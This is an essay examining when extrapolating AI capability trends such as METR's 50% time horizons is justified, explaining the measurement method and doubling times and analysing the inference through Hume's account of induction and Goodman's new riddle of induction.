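# When is it justified to extrapolate AI capability trends from few and recent data points?

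## What is being extrapolated, and from how many observations?

Extrapolation means inferring a value outside the range of the observations. Suppose a researcher has measured one AI system from March 2023 and another from August 2025. An estimate for a system released between those dates is an interpolation, and an estimate for 2028 is an extrapolation. Both require assumptions about unmeasured points, but if the quantity only rises, the two measurements limit how wrong the interpolation can be, while they set no upper limit on the value in 2028.

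Forecasters of AI usually extrapolate exponential growth, which is growth by a constant factor per unit of time. Its natural summary is the doubling time. A quantity that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year and sixteenfold in two. If $H_0$ is the value today and $D$ the doubling time, the value after a time $t$ is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}, \qquad \text{or equally} \qquad \log_2 H(t) = \log_2 H_0 + \frac{t}{D}.$$

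The right-hand form explains why charts of AI progress so often use a logarithmic scale. Equal distances on this scale represent equal ratios, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from ten hours to twenty. Exponential growth appears as a straight line with slope $1/D$, and forecasting means extending that line.

The best-known trend line of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a small nonprofit that tests AI systems. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying METR's chart for signs that the boom is slowing or speeding up.

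### How METR arrives at a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to express what an AI system can do in a unit people already understand, human working time. A system's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

That number is based on a suite of tasks. The version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as examples. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

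METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (the *n*-th root of the product of *n* times), which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task typically has about four attempts. METR has no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

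Next the AI system tries every task several times. METR's account gives six runs per task, while Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives around eight. The model works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and runs the loop in which it acts and reads the results. Each run ends in a pass or a fail, regardless of how long the AI system takes. The hours in a time horizon measure the difficulty of the task, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects the common reading of a two-hour horizon as two hours of unsupervised running.

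The passes and fails go into a logistic fit, one for each system. As METR set it out in a post of March 2026, the probability $p$ that a system succeeds at a task of human length $t$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where the fit chooses $h$ and $\beta$ so as to make the observed passes and fails as probable as possible. When $t$ equals $h$ the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The other number, $\beta$, governs how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With $\beta = 1$ the formula reduces to $h/(h+t)$, which is easy to check by hand: a system with a four-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be one hour. A smaller $\beta$ pulls the two horizons further apart.

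METR tests how much $h$ depends on which tasks are in the suite by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs many times and refitting the curve each time. The spread of the resulting estimates of $h$ gives the confidence interval.

This logistic curve is a function of task length and describes one system at one date. It is unrelated to the S-shaped curve that some people fit to AI progress over time, although the two share a formula and a name.

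METR uses calendar time only in the last step, when it plots each horizon on a logarithmic scale against the system's release date and fits a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates appear nowhere in the model that produces the horizons. The method could have produced horizons that grew by ten minutes a year, or fell, so their roughly exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

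### The series, and how many systems stand behind it

METR (2026) published the revised suite with new estimates for systems from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. The table below combines figures from that publication with figures from two other sources. The value for o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figures for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites a report in The Decoder.

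| System | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
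| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | on METR's chart since May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The January values are slightly too high for recent systems. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and changed those of earlier systems less. The systems in the last two rows are also measured much less reliably than the rest, because few tasks in the suite are hard enough to test them. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

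Each horizon summarises roughly a thousand runs, but each system counts as only one point in a trend over time, so more runs or tasks would make the points more precise without adding any. For the January revision, METR re-estimated only 14 systems, 11 of them state of the art, and kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it could not easily run again. The trend since 2019 therefore rested on 17 systems at most. Two of the 14 were versions of GPT-4 from 2023, which leaves no more than 12 for the trend since 2024. Additions up to May brought the total that Nguyen and Fithian analyse to 26.

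METR gives doubling times for three periods on both the old and new suites. The last column is calculated from the new figures.

| Systems released | Doubling time, old suite (170 tasks) | Doubling time, new suite (228 tasks) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

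METR rounds the longest of these to seven months, although 196 days is closer to six and a half. It gives no interval for the doubling time since 2024 on either suite.

These numbers depend on the starting date and the choice of tasks. Growth per year is nearly five times as large when the series starts in 2024 as when it starts in 2019. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, divided the old series differently and got doubling times of about 135 days for 2025 alone, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer history. When METR changed its task suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, though the AI systems themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably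 come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the series, noted in 2025 that growth might have accelerated in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says this early estimate rested on six data points and calls it "pretty speculative". The post treats the January revision as confirmation of the speed-up.

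METR added nothing to that chart between May and the autumn. The next update came on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. It also reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that the models do worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America attributes a doubling time of four months to the original plot, but the 2025 paper reported seven months, and four months fits only the more recent systems.

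### A second series: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which forecasters also extrapolate. Like METR's horizons, the index draws on item-response theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from the record of who answered what. As Nguyen and Fithian explain, Epoch does not tie its scores to an outside unit such as human time. This lets it combine many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one number, but makes that number harder to interpret. Four hours is twice two hours, but the zero point of an item-response scale is arbitrary, so a score of 160 is not twice a score of 80 in any useful sense. A trend on the index therefore has a slope in points per year but no meaningful doubling time.

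The two series can show different trends. When METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm in May 2026, Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was not far off trend on the Epoch index, which he considers the broader measure. In November, thezvi reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had found faster progress on that index too, with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. According to thezvi, the case for a faster trend depends on including Anthropic's unreleased models. With public models alone, one can still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent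 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

### One projection, worked through

Take Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, and ask what the longest horizon will be one year after its release. At a doubling time of 88.6 days a year contains 4.12 doublings, and

$$320 \times 2^{365/88.6} \approx 5560 \text{ minutes} \approx 93 \text{ hours}.$$

With a doubling time of 196.5 days, a year contains 1.86 doublings, and the same calculation gives about 19 hours, which is about half of a forty-hour working week. The first answer was more than two such weeks. The middle doubling time, 130.8 days, gives 37 hours.

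This gap comes almost entirely from the choice of which past period to extrapolate, rather than from uncertainty about the starting value. Applying both rates to the whole interval for Claude Opus 4.5 (170 to 729 minutes) gives 10 to 44 hours at the slow rate and 49 to 211 hours at the fast one, so the ranges don't overlap. After a second year, the two central estimates would differ by a factor of 23.

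In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member makes this calculation, starting from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and noting that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The writer adds that software forecasts made only a month earlier already feel much too conservative.

### What the inference assumes

Suppose a forecaster goes from the table of horizons to the claim that AI systems will soon do two weeks of a programmer's work on their own. That takes four premises:

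1. The measurements are sound.
2. The chosen curve, here an exponential with a particular doubling time, describes them.
3. The curve will continue to hold until the date of the forecast.
4. The future value means what the forecaster takes it to mean.

Each can be false while the others are true, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

Whether an extrapolation is sound depends partly on whether the forecaster needs the time horizon itself or its doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variant. If every horizon is too long by the same factor $c$, its logarithm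 is too large by the constant $\log c$, so the trend line moves up but its slope stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, which the available data could not rule out.

So the slope may be more reliable than the individual points. We still don't know whether a straight line is the right curve, since growth that later levels off can look much the same early on. Even a perfect fit to the past would not establish the third premise, which concerns dates with no data yet. A forecaster could also still be wrong about the programmer even if the 93 hours proved correct. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmark suggests.

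From here on, an extrapolation is *justified* if the forecaster supports these premises with reasons whose failure would count against the forecast, and *speculative* if the forecaster has no such reasons. The distinction concerns the support for a forecast when someone makes it, so speculative forecasts sometimes come true and justified ones sometimes miss.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* bases its forecast on a reason that later data could contradict. It predicts that the fast growth in time horizons since 2024 will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. If that share became large and horizons kept growing at the same pace, the reason would be wrong and the forecast would lose its support. A forecaster who counts every point above the trend line as confirmation and every point below it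 as noise gives up this kind of support, even if the line is very straight, because no data could count against the forecast.

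## How did Hume separate causal inference from projection by the imagination?

A forecast that a trend will hold until 2028 is a claim about things nobody has observed. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) asked what justifies such claims. He gave his answer in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) and reworked it in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). His answer is awkward to use against speculative forecasts because he traced both sound causal reasoning and idle fancy to the imagination. He therefore could not reject a belief merely because the imagination had produced it, and had to say which workings of the imagination deserve trust.

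### The argument on induction

A person who has often seen flames and felt their heat sees a new flame and expects heat. Hume, in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a short section of the *Treatise*, asks how the mind gets from one to the other. His argument has six premises:

1. Only the relation of cause and effect can take us from what we perceive or remember to something we don't.
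2. Nobody can discover an effect by inspecting its cause. We can always conceive of the flame without the heat, so we have to learn from experience that heat has followed flame in every past case. Hume calls this their constant conjunction.
3. If reason took us from the past cases to a new one, it would have to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones and that the course of nature stays the same. Commentators call this assumption the uniformity principle.
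4. Reason has two kinds of argument. Demonstrative arguments give certainty, as in mathematics, and probable arguments give less than certain conclusions about matters of fact.
5. No demonstrative argument can prove the uniformity principle, because we can conceive of a change in the course of nature without contradiction.
6. No probable argument can prove it either, because every probable argument already assumes that new cases will resemble old ones.

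Hume concludes that reason does not carry us from the flame to the heat.

It is easy to reason in the circle described in the sixth premise, for example by defending uniformity on the grounds that people have relied on it for centuries and it has served them well. Those centuries are past cases, and they bear on the next case only if it resembles them, which is the point in dispute. A forecaster who defends one AI trend by pointing to other trends that continued has the same problem.

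Hume's proof also depends on the fourth premise, that every argument is either demonstrative or probable. Millican (2012), in *Hume's 'Scepticism' about Induction*, traces this division to John Locke. If there were a third kind of argument, neither certain nor already dependent on uniformity, the proof would have a gap.

Hume considers one possible justification for expecting flames to produce heat next time, which is that they have produced it before and so must have a power that guarantees it. He replies that we never perceive this power, only qualities such as colour and shape. Past heat could show at most that a particular flame had the power at one moment. Supposing that the same flame still has it, or that a similar flame does, assumes uniformity again. The same reply applies to the claim that larger training runs have the power to produce more capable AI systems. Past runs are evidence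 of what those runs did, and extending that to future runs assumes uniformity. Modern accounts give knowledge of mechanisms a larger role in extrapolation, but such knowledge can't prove the uniformity principle either.

### Was he a sceptic about induction?

One side in this old debate cites Hume's negative argument and concludes that he thought induction had no basis in reason. The other cites the rest of his work, which is full of inductive reasoning and openly favours experimental science. Millican thinks the two bodies of evidence are compatible. On his reading, Hume showed that extrapolation from the observed to the unobserved has no independent rational warrant, but rejected the further assumption that we may rely on a method only if it has one.

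A third reading treats the argument as psychology. Hume asks which faculty produces the inference, and "not reason" could simply describe how minds work, without judging whether the inference is any good. But Hume also says that the attempt to argue from hidden powers has "no just foundation", which is a judgment and counts against a purely psychological reading. A purely dismissive reading is hard to reconcile with the rules for judging causes that he gives later in the same book. Millican's reading accommodates both the judgment and the rules.

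Millican bases much of this reading on the *Enquiry*, where Hume presents the argument again and then asks what follows from it. Descartes had recommended doubting our faculties until we can prove them reliable. Hume thought that this doubt, if anyone could attain it, would be incurable, since we would have to use those same faculties to remove it. On Millican's account, Hume gives our faculties some authority by default and expects the sceptic to find reasons to mistrust them. The remaining scepticism is a kind of modesty. Hume writes that since we can't give a satisfactory reason for believing, even after a thousand experiments, that a stone will fall, we should hardly expect to settle the origin of worlds.

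The problem of induction applies to the prediction that a stone will fall as much as to a forecast of 93-hour time horizons. Anyone who rejects the forecast only because the future might not resemble the past would have to reject the prediction about the stone too. An objection to the forecast in particular must rest on some difference between the two cases, and Hume offers several.

### Custom, and two senses of "imagination"

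We infer heat from a flame through custom, Hume's word for the habit of expecting what has regularly followed before. After we have experienced the two together often enough, the sight of a flame brings the idea of heat to mind so forcefully that we believe the heat is there.

Custom, though, works by associating ideas, and Hume says that ideas unite in the imagination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* therefore lists probable reasoning among the functions of the "inclusive imagination". Hume says in a footnote that he uses the word "imagination" in two senses. He means the whole faculty by which we form our fainter ideas when he contrasts it with memory, but excludes demonstrative and probable reasoning when he contrasts it with reason. Calling a belief a product of the imagination is a criticism only in the narrower sense.

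Hume tries to set a boundary for the narrower sense in *Of the modern philosophy*. He has criticized the ancient philosophers for following their imagination, and he expects the objection that he does the same. So he distinguishes principles of the imagination that are permanent, irresistible and universal from others that are "changeable, weak, and irregular". His example of a permanent principle is the customary step from causes to effects and from effects to causes, and he calls such principles the foundation of all our thoughts and actions.

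How hard a belief is to resist doesn't yet give us a test for forecasts, because it is a fact about the believer. In Hume's own counterexample, a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage trembles even though he knows from experience that the iron will hold him. He has learned to associate heights with falls, and the height affects him so strongly that the strength of the cage doesn't lessen his fear. Both his fear and his knowledge that he is safe come from custom.

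Hume separates causal inference from projection by comparing cases. Most causes come mixed with circumstances that contribute nothing to the effect. If such a circumstance accompanies the cause often enough, the imagination will expect the effect from the circumstance alone. We correct this by reflecting on cases in which the effect occurred without the circumstance. The general rules we use for that correction also come from experience, so they too depend on custom. Hume grants that a sceptic may enjoy watching one habit of the mind correct another, but he thinks ordinary people mostly follow the uncorrected habit and wise people the corrected one.

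Hume therefore distinguishes custom that someone has checked against varied cases from custom that nobody has checked. Straightness on a logarithmic chart may well be one of what he calls superfluous circumstances. A forecaster who has seen other straight lines continue, such as the one for the number of transistors on a chip, will naturally expect METR's line to continue too. But the resemblance matters only if the two trends have similar causes, and the look of the charts is no evidence that they do.

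### The galley

Hume comes closest to discussing the psychology of trend lines in a section of the *Treatise* about our belief that things continue to exist when nobody perceives them. Applying that section to forecasts is reasoning by analogy.

Hume is sitting in his room, facing the fire, when he hears a noise like a door turning on its hinges, and a porter walks in with a letter. Whenever he has traced such a noise before, it came from a door. He can't see the door now, but he supposes that it still exists behind him, because otherwise the noise would contradict all his past experience.

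Hume has never observed the noise and the sight of a door in constant conjunction, because the conjunction broke every time he turned his head or shut his eyes. So when he supposes that the door still exists while he isn't perceiving it, he supposes more regularity than he has observed. Custom alone can't account for this, since a habit can't be more regular than the experiences that formed it. Hume suggests that the imagination also contributes, because once set going it tends to keep going when it no longer has an object, "like a galley put in motion by the oars".

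Hume had used the same principle to explain the mathematical idea of perfect equality. We compare lengths by several rough standards, correct each by the others, and then imagine a perfect standard that none of them reached. Drawing a line through scattered measurements is similar, in that the line is more exact than any of the points. A statistician who averages out measurement error has a reason to do so, which is evidence that the errors are random, but the mind in the galley passage has no such reason and continues because it was already moving.

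Hume's argument gives forecasters a rule: observed regularity is no basis for inferring greater regularity in what nobody has observed. METR's doubling time is more than twice as long for systems released since 2019 as for those released since 2024, so projecting a single constant doubling time means expecting a steadier future than the past has been. A forecaster who follows Hume's rule would expect the pace to keep varying. For the year after Claude Opus 4.5, that means a horizon between 19 and 93 hours, and even this range assumes that the pace will stay within its past limits.

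There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the analogy with forecasting. Nearly everyone rightly believes that the unseen door exists, so a conclusion can go beyond the observed regularity and still be true. Hume is also mostly filling gaps between observations, which is closer to interpolation, while a forecaster has observations only from before the period being forecast.

Hume's belief in the door also has support that a trend line usually lacks. He says the supposition that the door still exists is entirely arbitrary at first, but gains force because nothing else reconciles the noise with his past experience. Many curves pass close to METR's points, and some keep rising after 2026 while others flatten, so the data do not single out one continuation the way the noise and the porter do the door.

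### Few cases, and recent ones

Hume, in *Of the probability of causes*, says that belief in a causal connection grows by degrees. The first instance has little or no force, and each further instance adds more, so full assurance comes slowly. Where experience is mixed, we expect the same proportions in the future. If nineteen of every twenty ships that put to sea have returned, we give every past voyage equal weight and expect nineteen of the next twenty to return and one to sink.

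Yet Hume also says that one experiment can be enough to establish a cause, if it is done with "a careful removal of all foreign and superfluous circumstances". He argues that this is consistent with his theory of habit. Although one case can't form a habit, millions of cases support the broader principle that like objects in like circumstances produce like effects, and a careful experiment lets us apply that principle to something new. He adds elsewhere that adults almost never reason without any prior experience.

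Hume can therefore accept an inference from few observations if the observer has excluded enough other circumstances. If a laboratory trained two models that were identical except that one got ten times the computing power, the comparison would come close to his single experiment. We might learn more from it about the effect of computing power than from a dozen points on METR's chart. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, developers changed the computing power, the training methods and much else. The rise in time horizons is real, but the chart doesn't show how much each change contributed.

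Recent cases raise a separate problem because fresh memories have more influence on people's beliefs. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, lists this influence among four forms of probability that, according to Hume, sway people although philosophers reject them. Hume's example is a drunkard who has watched a companion die of drink. He fears the same fate for a while, but feels safe again as the memory fades, although the danger hasn't changed. Philosophers object that an argument should not be stronger today than it will be in a month.

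A forecaster can have a good reason to use AI's doubling time since 2024 instead of the one since 2019, even though this may look like replacing equal weights with the drunkard's weights. One of Hume's rules is that a difference in the effects of two similar objects must come from something in which they differ. So if the pace changed in 2024, something in the causes changed. A forecaster who can say what it was has a reason to set the older systems aside, because they no longer resemble the ones in question closely enough. Training by reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, since OpenAI released a first version of its "reasoning" model o1 in September 2024. Anyone who gives this reason must also expect the faster rate to end when reinforcement learning stops producing gains. Someone who prefers the recent points because they are vivid is not committed to that expectation and, on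 Hume's account, has no argument for the preference.

### The rules for judging causes

Hume gives eight rules. Several are unsurprising: the cause comes before the effect, the two are close together in space and time, and the same cause always produces the same effect. Two of the later rules apply directly to trends.

Under Hume's seventh rule, if an effect rises and falls with its cause, we may treat it as a sum of smaller effects, each produced by a part of the cause. Hume then warns against drawing this conclusion from a few experiments. Heat gives pleasure, and reducing the heat reduces the pleasure, but it does not follow that more heat will always give more pleasure, since beyond a certain point it causes pain. The mistake is one of extrapolation, because the false conclusion is about temperatures above the comfortable level. The experiments were all at or below that level, so they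 cannot show where pleasure turns to pain.

Under the eighth rule, an object that exists for some time in full perfection without producing an effect cannot be the effect's sole cause. Calendar time fails this test, because years passed at the same rate long before any machine could do one minute of a programmer's work. So the passing of time alone does not raise time horizons, even though time is the horizontal axis of METR's chart and the only explanatory variable in the fitted line.

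### What repeats in a capability trend?

Hume's theory requires a conjunction that has occurred many times, and it isn't obvious that a capability trend contains one. Each date happens only once, and each new record is a level that no system had reached before. If the inference goes from "November 2026" to "a horizon of so many hours", there are no past instances of either.

The defender of the trend has a good answer, which is that the doubling repeats. The best system's horizon doubles, and some months later it doubles again. The increase from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes is a factor of about 91, or six and a half doublings. Hume requires the instances to resemble one another, not to be identical, just as tomorrow's sunrise will count as another sunrise even though its date has never occurred before.

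Hume even allows custom to work on rates of change. When he returns to his room after an hour and finds that the fire has burned lower, he is not puzzled, because he has often seen a similar change take place in a similar time. If an hour's burning counts as a repeatable kind of event, then a doubling in an AI capability trend arguably does too.

The main problem is that Hume had seen many fires catch, burn down and go out, so he knew what an hour does to a fire at each stage. METR's chart records a single rise that is still under way, and each new system adds another reading of that rise. Someone who looked twelve times at the first fire he had ever seen, while it was still growing, would have twelve observations of fire getting bigger and none of it going out. AI systems are somewhat more independent than repeated looks at one fire, since rival companies build them, but those companies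 use similar hardware and methods, so whatever slowed one might well slow the others.

The number of instances is also unclear, because it depends on the size of step the forecaster chooses. The same rise contains six and a half doublings, about two tenfold increases, or more than 450 increases of one per cent. If belief grows with the number of instances, the forecaster could become as confident as he liked by choosing a smaller step, without measuring anything new. Hume rules this out when he says that a person who deliberately repeats an idea in his mind, with only one past experience behind it, ends up no more inclined to believe it than if he had considered it once. The choice of step is part of a wider problem, Nelson Goodman's riddle about which descriptions of the past we may extend to the future.

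The conjunction has not been constant either. On METR's figures from January 2026, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 5 minutes for GPT-4o, which is half a doubling in fourteen months. It then rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is six doublings in eighteen months. The confidence intervals of GPT-4 and GPT-4o overlap, so the early pace is uncertain, and measurement error may explain some of the contrast. Still, "a doubling follows every few months" describes the second period far better than the first.

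The defender might appeal to the regularity of the later steps. Hume's remark about old books is useful here. He asks why we still believe that Julius Caesar existed, although the evidence has been copied an enormous number of times and each copy could have introduced an error. He answers that the links in this chain of copies are all of the same kind. Each depends on the fidelity of printers and copyists, so once we know one link we know them all, and the mind moves easily from one to the next.

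A chain of doublings looks like this on a logarithmic scale, where every step has the same height. But with the books, we know what makes the links alike. To say the same of doublings, we would need reason to think that whatever took systems from four-minute to eight-minute tasks will also take them from two-week to four-week tasks. It may, but the longer tasks may also require abilities that the shorter ones didn't, and according to Hume an experiment loses force as the new case grows less like the old.

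A better candidate for the repeated conjunction would be a regular relation between developers' inputs, such as computing power and research effort, and the resulting horizon, without reference to the date. Inputs can recur in different combinations, at different companies and on different dates, so a forecaster can vary them and check which ones matter. The forecast would then also need a prediction of the inputs, which could fail even if the causal relation held. Any reasons for that prediction could at least be checked, as plans for data centres can. "Horizons double every few months" combines the causal relation and the prediction of inputs in a single number, so a forecaster who has only that number cannot tell which was wrong when the forecast fails.

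### Hume in the debate about AI risk

People also cite Hume in arguments about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI systems kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The empiricist argument is roughly that we learn about causes from experience and nobody has experience of a superintelligent system, so estimates of the risk depend on long chains of abstract reasoning. History also depends on so many circumstances that even good reasoning about it tends to miss something. Proponents conclude that people should widen their error bars and distrust anyone who sounds sure.

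In the fourth section of the *Enquiry* (reproduced by Luminarium), Hume says that even a person of very strong natural reason could not discover the causes or effects of an entirely new object by examining it. His example is Adam, newly created with perfect rational faculties. If a superintelligent system would be an entirely new object, this counts against armchair predictions of its behaviour. But existing AI systems resemble future ones to some degree, and Hume allows that an inference by analogy keeps some force as long as any resemblance remains.

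A common objection is that wider error bars do not favour low estimates. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that she will later have good reason to put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or more. Her estimate today should equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates she might hold later, so it can't be lower than 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. A person who stresses how little anyone knows and also puts the risk at one in ten thousand is being inconsistent. Uncertainty is a reason to raise very low estimates as well as to lower very high ones. People who advise others to "be less certain" therefore also need to say whose estimate should change and in which direction.

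Another objection is that if only observation can settle how more powerful systems behave, the quickest way to learn is to build them, which is what pessimists consider dangerous. An empiricist can answer that controlled studies of weaker systems provide some of the evidence, but this again relies on analogy from weaker systems to stronger ones.

If knowledge of causes comes from experience, as empiricism holds, even a very intelligent machine would have to run experiments and could not develop new weapons by reasoning alone. But Hume also thought that someone with extensive background experience can learn a new cause from one well-prepared trial. This weakens the argument considerably, because a system trained on the record of human science might need few experiments.

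Hume's view of long chains of reasoning supports the empiricist case less than that case suggests. He observes that conviction fades as an argument gets longer. But he discusses this in the same section as the drunkard's fear, among influences on belief that philosophers reject, because conviction fades even when each step is conclusive. Length does weaken an argument whose steps are only probable. If five steps are each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. This is a reason to estimate the probability of each step rather than ignore the argument, and it applies equally to the four premises that lead from METR's chart to a claim about a programmer's job.

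## Which description of past progress should be carried forward?

On Hume's account, people expect what has regularly followed before. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that any run of observations contains many regularities, and we expect only some of them to continue. Hume's account leaves open which ones, a problem Goodman called the new riddle of induction. According to *The New Riddle of Induction*, an essay on LessWrong, Goodman thought Hume's original problem had already been dissolved, because nobody can guarantee a prediction and it was a mistake to ask for a guarantee. For Goodman, the remaining problem was to say which predictions the evidence supports.

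### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. We conclude that all emeralds are green, including those still in the ground. Goodman then defines the word "grue" using any fixed future date, say the end of 2027. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody does.

Every emerald examined so far is green, and someone examined it before the end of 2027, so every one of them is also grue. A thousand green emeralds are a thousand grue emeralds. The hypothesis that all emeralds are grue therefore has exactly as many past instances as the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. But for an emerald that someone first examines in 2028, one hypothesis predicts green and the other predicts blue. (No stone has to change colour for this. If all emeralds were grue, the ones nobody had reached in time would have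 been blue all along.)

*Goodman's new riddle of induction*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, concludes that some generalizations gain no support from their instances. Goodman calls a description projectible if its past instances support expecting more of the same. The riddle is to say why "green" is projectible and "grue" isn't. Thirty years after the book, Goodman (1984) still held that a valid induction needs the right categories as well as the right logical form. Wrong categories, he wrote, "will make an induction invalid no matter how true the conclusion". A category sorts things and is neither true nor false, so no counterexample can refute "grue".

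Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial, as most people first do, just because its definition mentions a date. Whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on which words we start with. Suppose a thing is "bleen" if someone examines it before the end of 2027 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their ordinary colour words would need a date to define "green": a thing is green if someone examines it before the end of 2027 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. Working scientists can ignore such words, but Goodman wanted a theory of induction that explains why they are right to.

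Norton, in *Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green*, accepts that the two pairs of words are symmetrical but denies that the symmetry usually extends to the rest of the world. Emeralds are beryl made green by traces of chromium or vanadium, which are in the stone whether or not anyone has looked at it by 2027. To restore the symmetry, one would have to imagine a world containing almost nothing except emeralds, or rewrite all of science in grue-like terms. Norton compares this rewriting to the fable in which everything, including rulers, expands overnight. In his view, Goodman's argument defeats only rules of induction that use nothing but the pattern of past instances.

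### Doubling until 2027

A forecaster who reads a date off a trend line often does look at nothing except the pattern. Consider two hypotheses about METR's series:

- The 50% time horizon doubles every seven months.
- The 50% time horizon doubles every seven months until the end of 2027 and then stays flat.

Every system that METR has measured came out before the end of 2027, so the data points fit both hypotheses equally well. The two forecasts agree until the end of 2027, and three years later they differ by a factor of about 35. More systems and narrower confidence intervals wouldn't show which hypothesis is right unless some of the systems came out after the supposed stop.

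Goodman's reply also applies to the objection that the second hypothesis seems contrived because it mentions a date. Suppose a clock kept pace with the calendar until the end of 2027 and then stopped. The second hypothesis would then be the simple one, since the horizon would double every seven months by that clock. The first hypothesis would need an exception, because the horizon would keep rising after the clock stopped.

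Nobody tells the time that way, but quantities that matter to AI progress could behave like such a clock. Suppose that horizons depend on how much computing power developers use to train a system, and that this training compute stops growing at the end of 2027 because developers reach the limit of their money or electricity. The rule "the horizon doubles each time training compute grows by a certain factor" would be an ordinary causal regularity. It contains no date, but it would produce exactly the plateau of the second hypothesis.

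The trend differs from the emeralds because many kinds of growth have stopped, whereas we have no reason at all to expect blue emeralds. The second hypothesis is grue-like because it includes a date without a reason for it. If someone points to a limit on electricity, other people can check that claim. The first hypothesis has no date, but it also includes no reason why growth should continue through 2028.

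### A straight line depends on its axes

Forecasters often say that they are simply continuing the line. Whether there is a line to continue depends on what they plot.

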